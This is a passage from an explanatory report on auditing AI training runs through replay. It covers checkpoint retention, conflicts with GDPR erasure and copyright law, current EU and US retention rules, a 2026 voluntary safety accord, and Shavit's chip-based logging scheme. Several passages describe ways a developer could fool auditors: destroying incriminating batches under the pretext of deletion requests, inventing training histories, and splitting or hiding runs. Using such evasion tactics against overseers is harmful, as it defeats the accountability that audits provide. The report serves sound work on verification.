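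The developer can avoid the loss by saving the full training state before deleting the example. In the toy run, an engineer would replay from step 400 to step 437, save the state, and then delete the example. Later replays would start from step 437. This is practical for a handful of requests, but storing 61,000 extra states of the large model for five years would cost about $72 million at the prices used earlier. The developer also can't wait long to process requests together, because EU law normally gives companies a month to respond.

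Abdullah X's system replays training with the deleted example blanked out. This produces the model that would have resulted if the example had been blank from the start, which may be what the developer wants to release after a deletion. An auditor investigating the original model can use it only as an approximate replay.

A dishonest developer could also destroy an incriminating batch and claim that someone had asked for the data to be removed. A dated log of deletion requests would help, as would a separate hash of every example, made during the run. The auditor could then confirm that the remaining examples are genuine and count the missing ones. Each hash should include a secret random number, as in ReplayAudit, and the developer should destroy that number along with the example.

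Abdullah X points out that keeping an identifier in the list of examples may conflict with a deletion policy if the identifier reveals who someone is, and suggests replacing it with a coded marker. Removing an example from the replay data does not delete any copies in backups and caches, or undo its influence on the saved checkpoints.

### What can a developer lawfully keep?

The right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has exceptions for personal data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend itself against legal claims. A law requiring replayable training records might therefore give developers grounds to keep some data they would otherwise have to delete. A voluntary promise to support audits would not create such a legal obligation.

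It is less clear whether the checkpoints themselves can contain personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators have to judge each case. A developer who deletes the data but keeps hundreds of checkpoints trained on it may still hold personal data.

Copyright law may also limit how long a company can keep its training data. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Research organizations may also keep them to verify research results. The directive doesn't explicitly give companies that permission, so it's uncertain whether they could keep the copies for an audit years later.

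Sending the data elsewhere is harder still. Hatta (2026) explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that many training datasets can't lawfully be redistributed, because they contain personal information or copyrighted work, or because the copyright exception that allowed the copying doesn't allow sharing the copies. This favors running the replay on the developer's machines rather than in a third party's facility. For licensed data, the simplest solution is to negotiate audit terms before training, which could let the developer keep a sealed copy for audits after the licence ends.

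### What current rules require developers to keep

None of the retention duties described here requires a developer to keep intermediate checkpoints or the records needed for a replay.

The EU has the most detailed requirements. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. (The example with 70 billion weights would need about 6.3 × 10^24, so it would fall below the line.) Two measures in the chapter set retention periods:

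- **Ten years after the model goes on the market**, for descriptions of its architecture, its use in larger systems, its evaluations and its safety measures.
- **At least five years**, for information about serious incidents.

These are mostly descriptions and results. Developers who sign the Code also agree to run simpler evaluations during development, at points they might define by time or computing used. They have to keep a record of those evaluations but not the weights they tested. An auditor in 2035 might learn that a model failed to write working attacks halfway through training, but would have no right under these measures to a copy of the model from that point to run a better test.

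The chapter's definition of "reproducibility" also concerns evaluations, not training. But the chapter's reason for keeping incident records early, that the relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a company notices a problem, applies just as well to training records.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the broader documentation that the AI Act requires for general-purpose models. This includes a description of the training process and information about the type and origin of the data, both of which a developer can provide without keeping any of the training batches.

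US state laws have focused on safety plans and incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If they redact it, they have to keep the full text for five years. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Neither required records that would let anyone repeat the training.

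The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees all of this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page, deliberately light-touch pact.

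The companies later agreed to hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Neither the four layers nor the deadlines require the companies to keep checkpoints or training records. The companies could still add this requirement to their January standards. Without it, an auditor who wants to know how a model changed during training will depend on whatever the developer saved.

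The clearest request for intermediate checkpoints comes from the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, not from a law. The framework grades how much of a model its developer has released, and Hatta notes that its highest grade requires the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and log files. Even a release that earns this grade wouldn't guarantee an exact replay, because someone who rebuilds the model from it may get different weights.

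### Making the chips keep a record

All these records come from the developer, who could leave out an entire training run. Shavit's 2023 proposal addresses this by having the chips record what they were doing:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses the computation and copies the part of the model in its memory to the developer's storage. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in false weights just beforehand.
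2. The chip computes a hash of the copy and stores it where the developer can't change it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to supply a matching training transcript, which includes the settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints. The inspector checks it by re-running segments in the trusted cluster.

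Inspectors don't need to visit every chip. Suppose a training run lasts 30 days and uses one in every 100 of a company's chips, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. A chip that took part then has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot from the run, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.95% chance of being useful evidence. The chance of finding at least one after inspecting s chips is

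1 − (1 − 0.0095)^s

which reaches 90% at 242 chips.

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. For a company with 100,000 chips, Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to check about 2,980 of them a year to detect a run the size of PaLM, but only 60 a year for a run about 50 times as large.

The hardest part is verifying that the transcript is genuine. A developer might invent a harmless training history that ends in the logged weights, or report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To address the second trick, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights generated from a short, known seed. To make histories harder to invent, the chip could also log a hash of the settings and batches before training starts, when the developer can't know which weights a later snapshot will capture. This doesn't easily extend to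 reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training.

Shavit left open the problem of how to check transcripts securely. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud worked on this later the same year, but their methods can't detect small additions of undeclared data. Shavit had also assumed that two runs of the same training would gradually diverge, so inspectors would have to accept approximate matches. But if a run is built to use deterministic training, a replay could reproduce the logged hash exactly, and the developer wouldn't have to store the snapshot itself.

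The chips are a separate obstacle because manufacturers would have to build in the security features, and many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023 lacked them. Model training is also hard to distinguish from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, at the chip level, so some chips would have to be exempt. Liu and Sharma's certificates don't require special chips, but the developer controls the machine that produces the certificates.

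Developers can adopt part of Shavit's plan without new chips or laws. Shavit suggests that they publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs and help one another check them. This would commit developers to a record of their declared runs before anyone knows which steps an auditor will ask about, though it wouldn't reveal a secret run.
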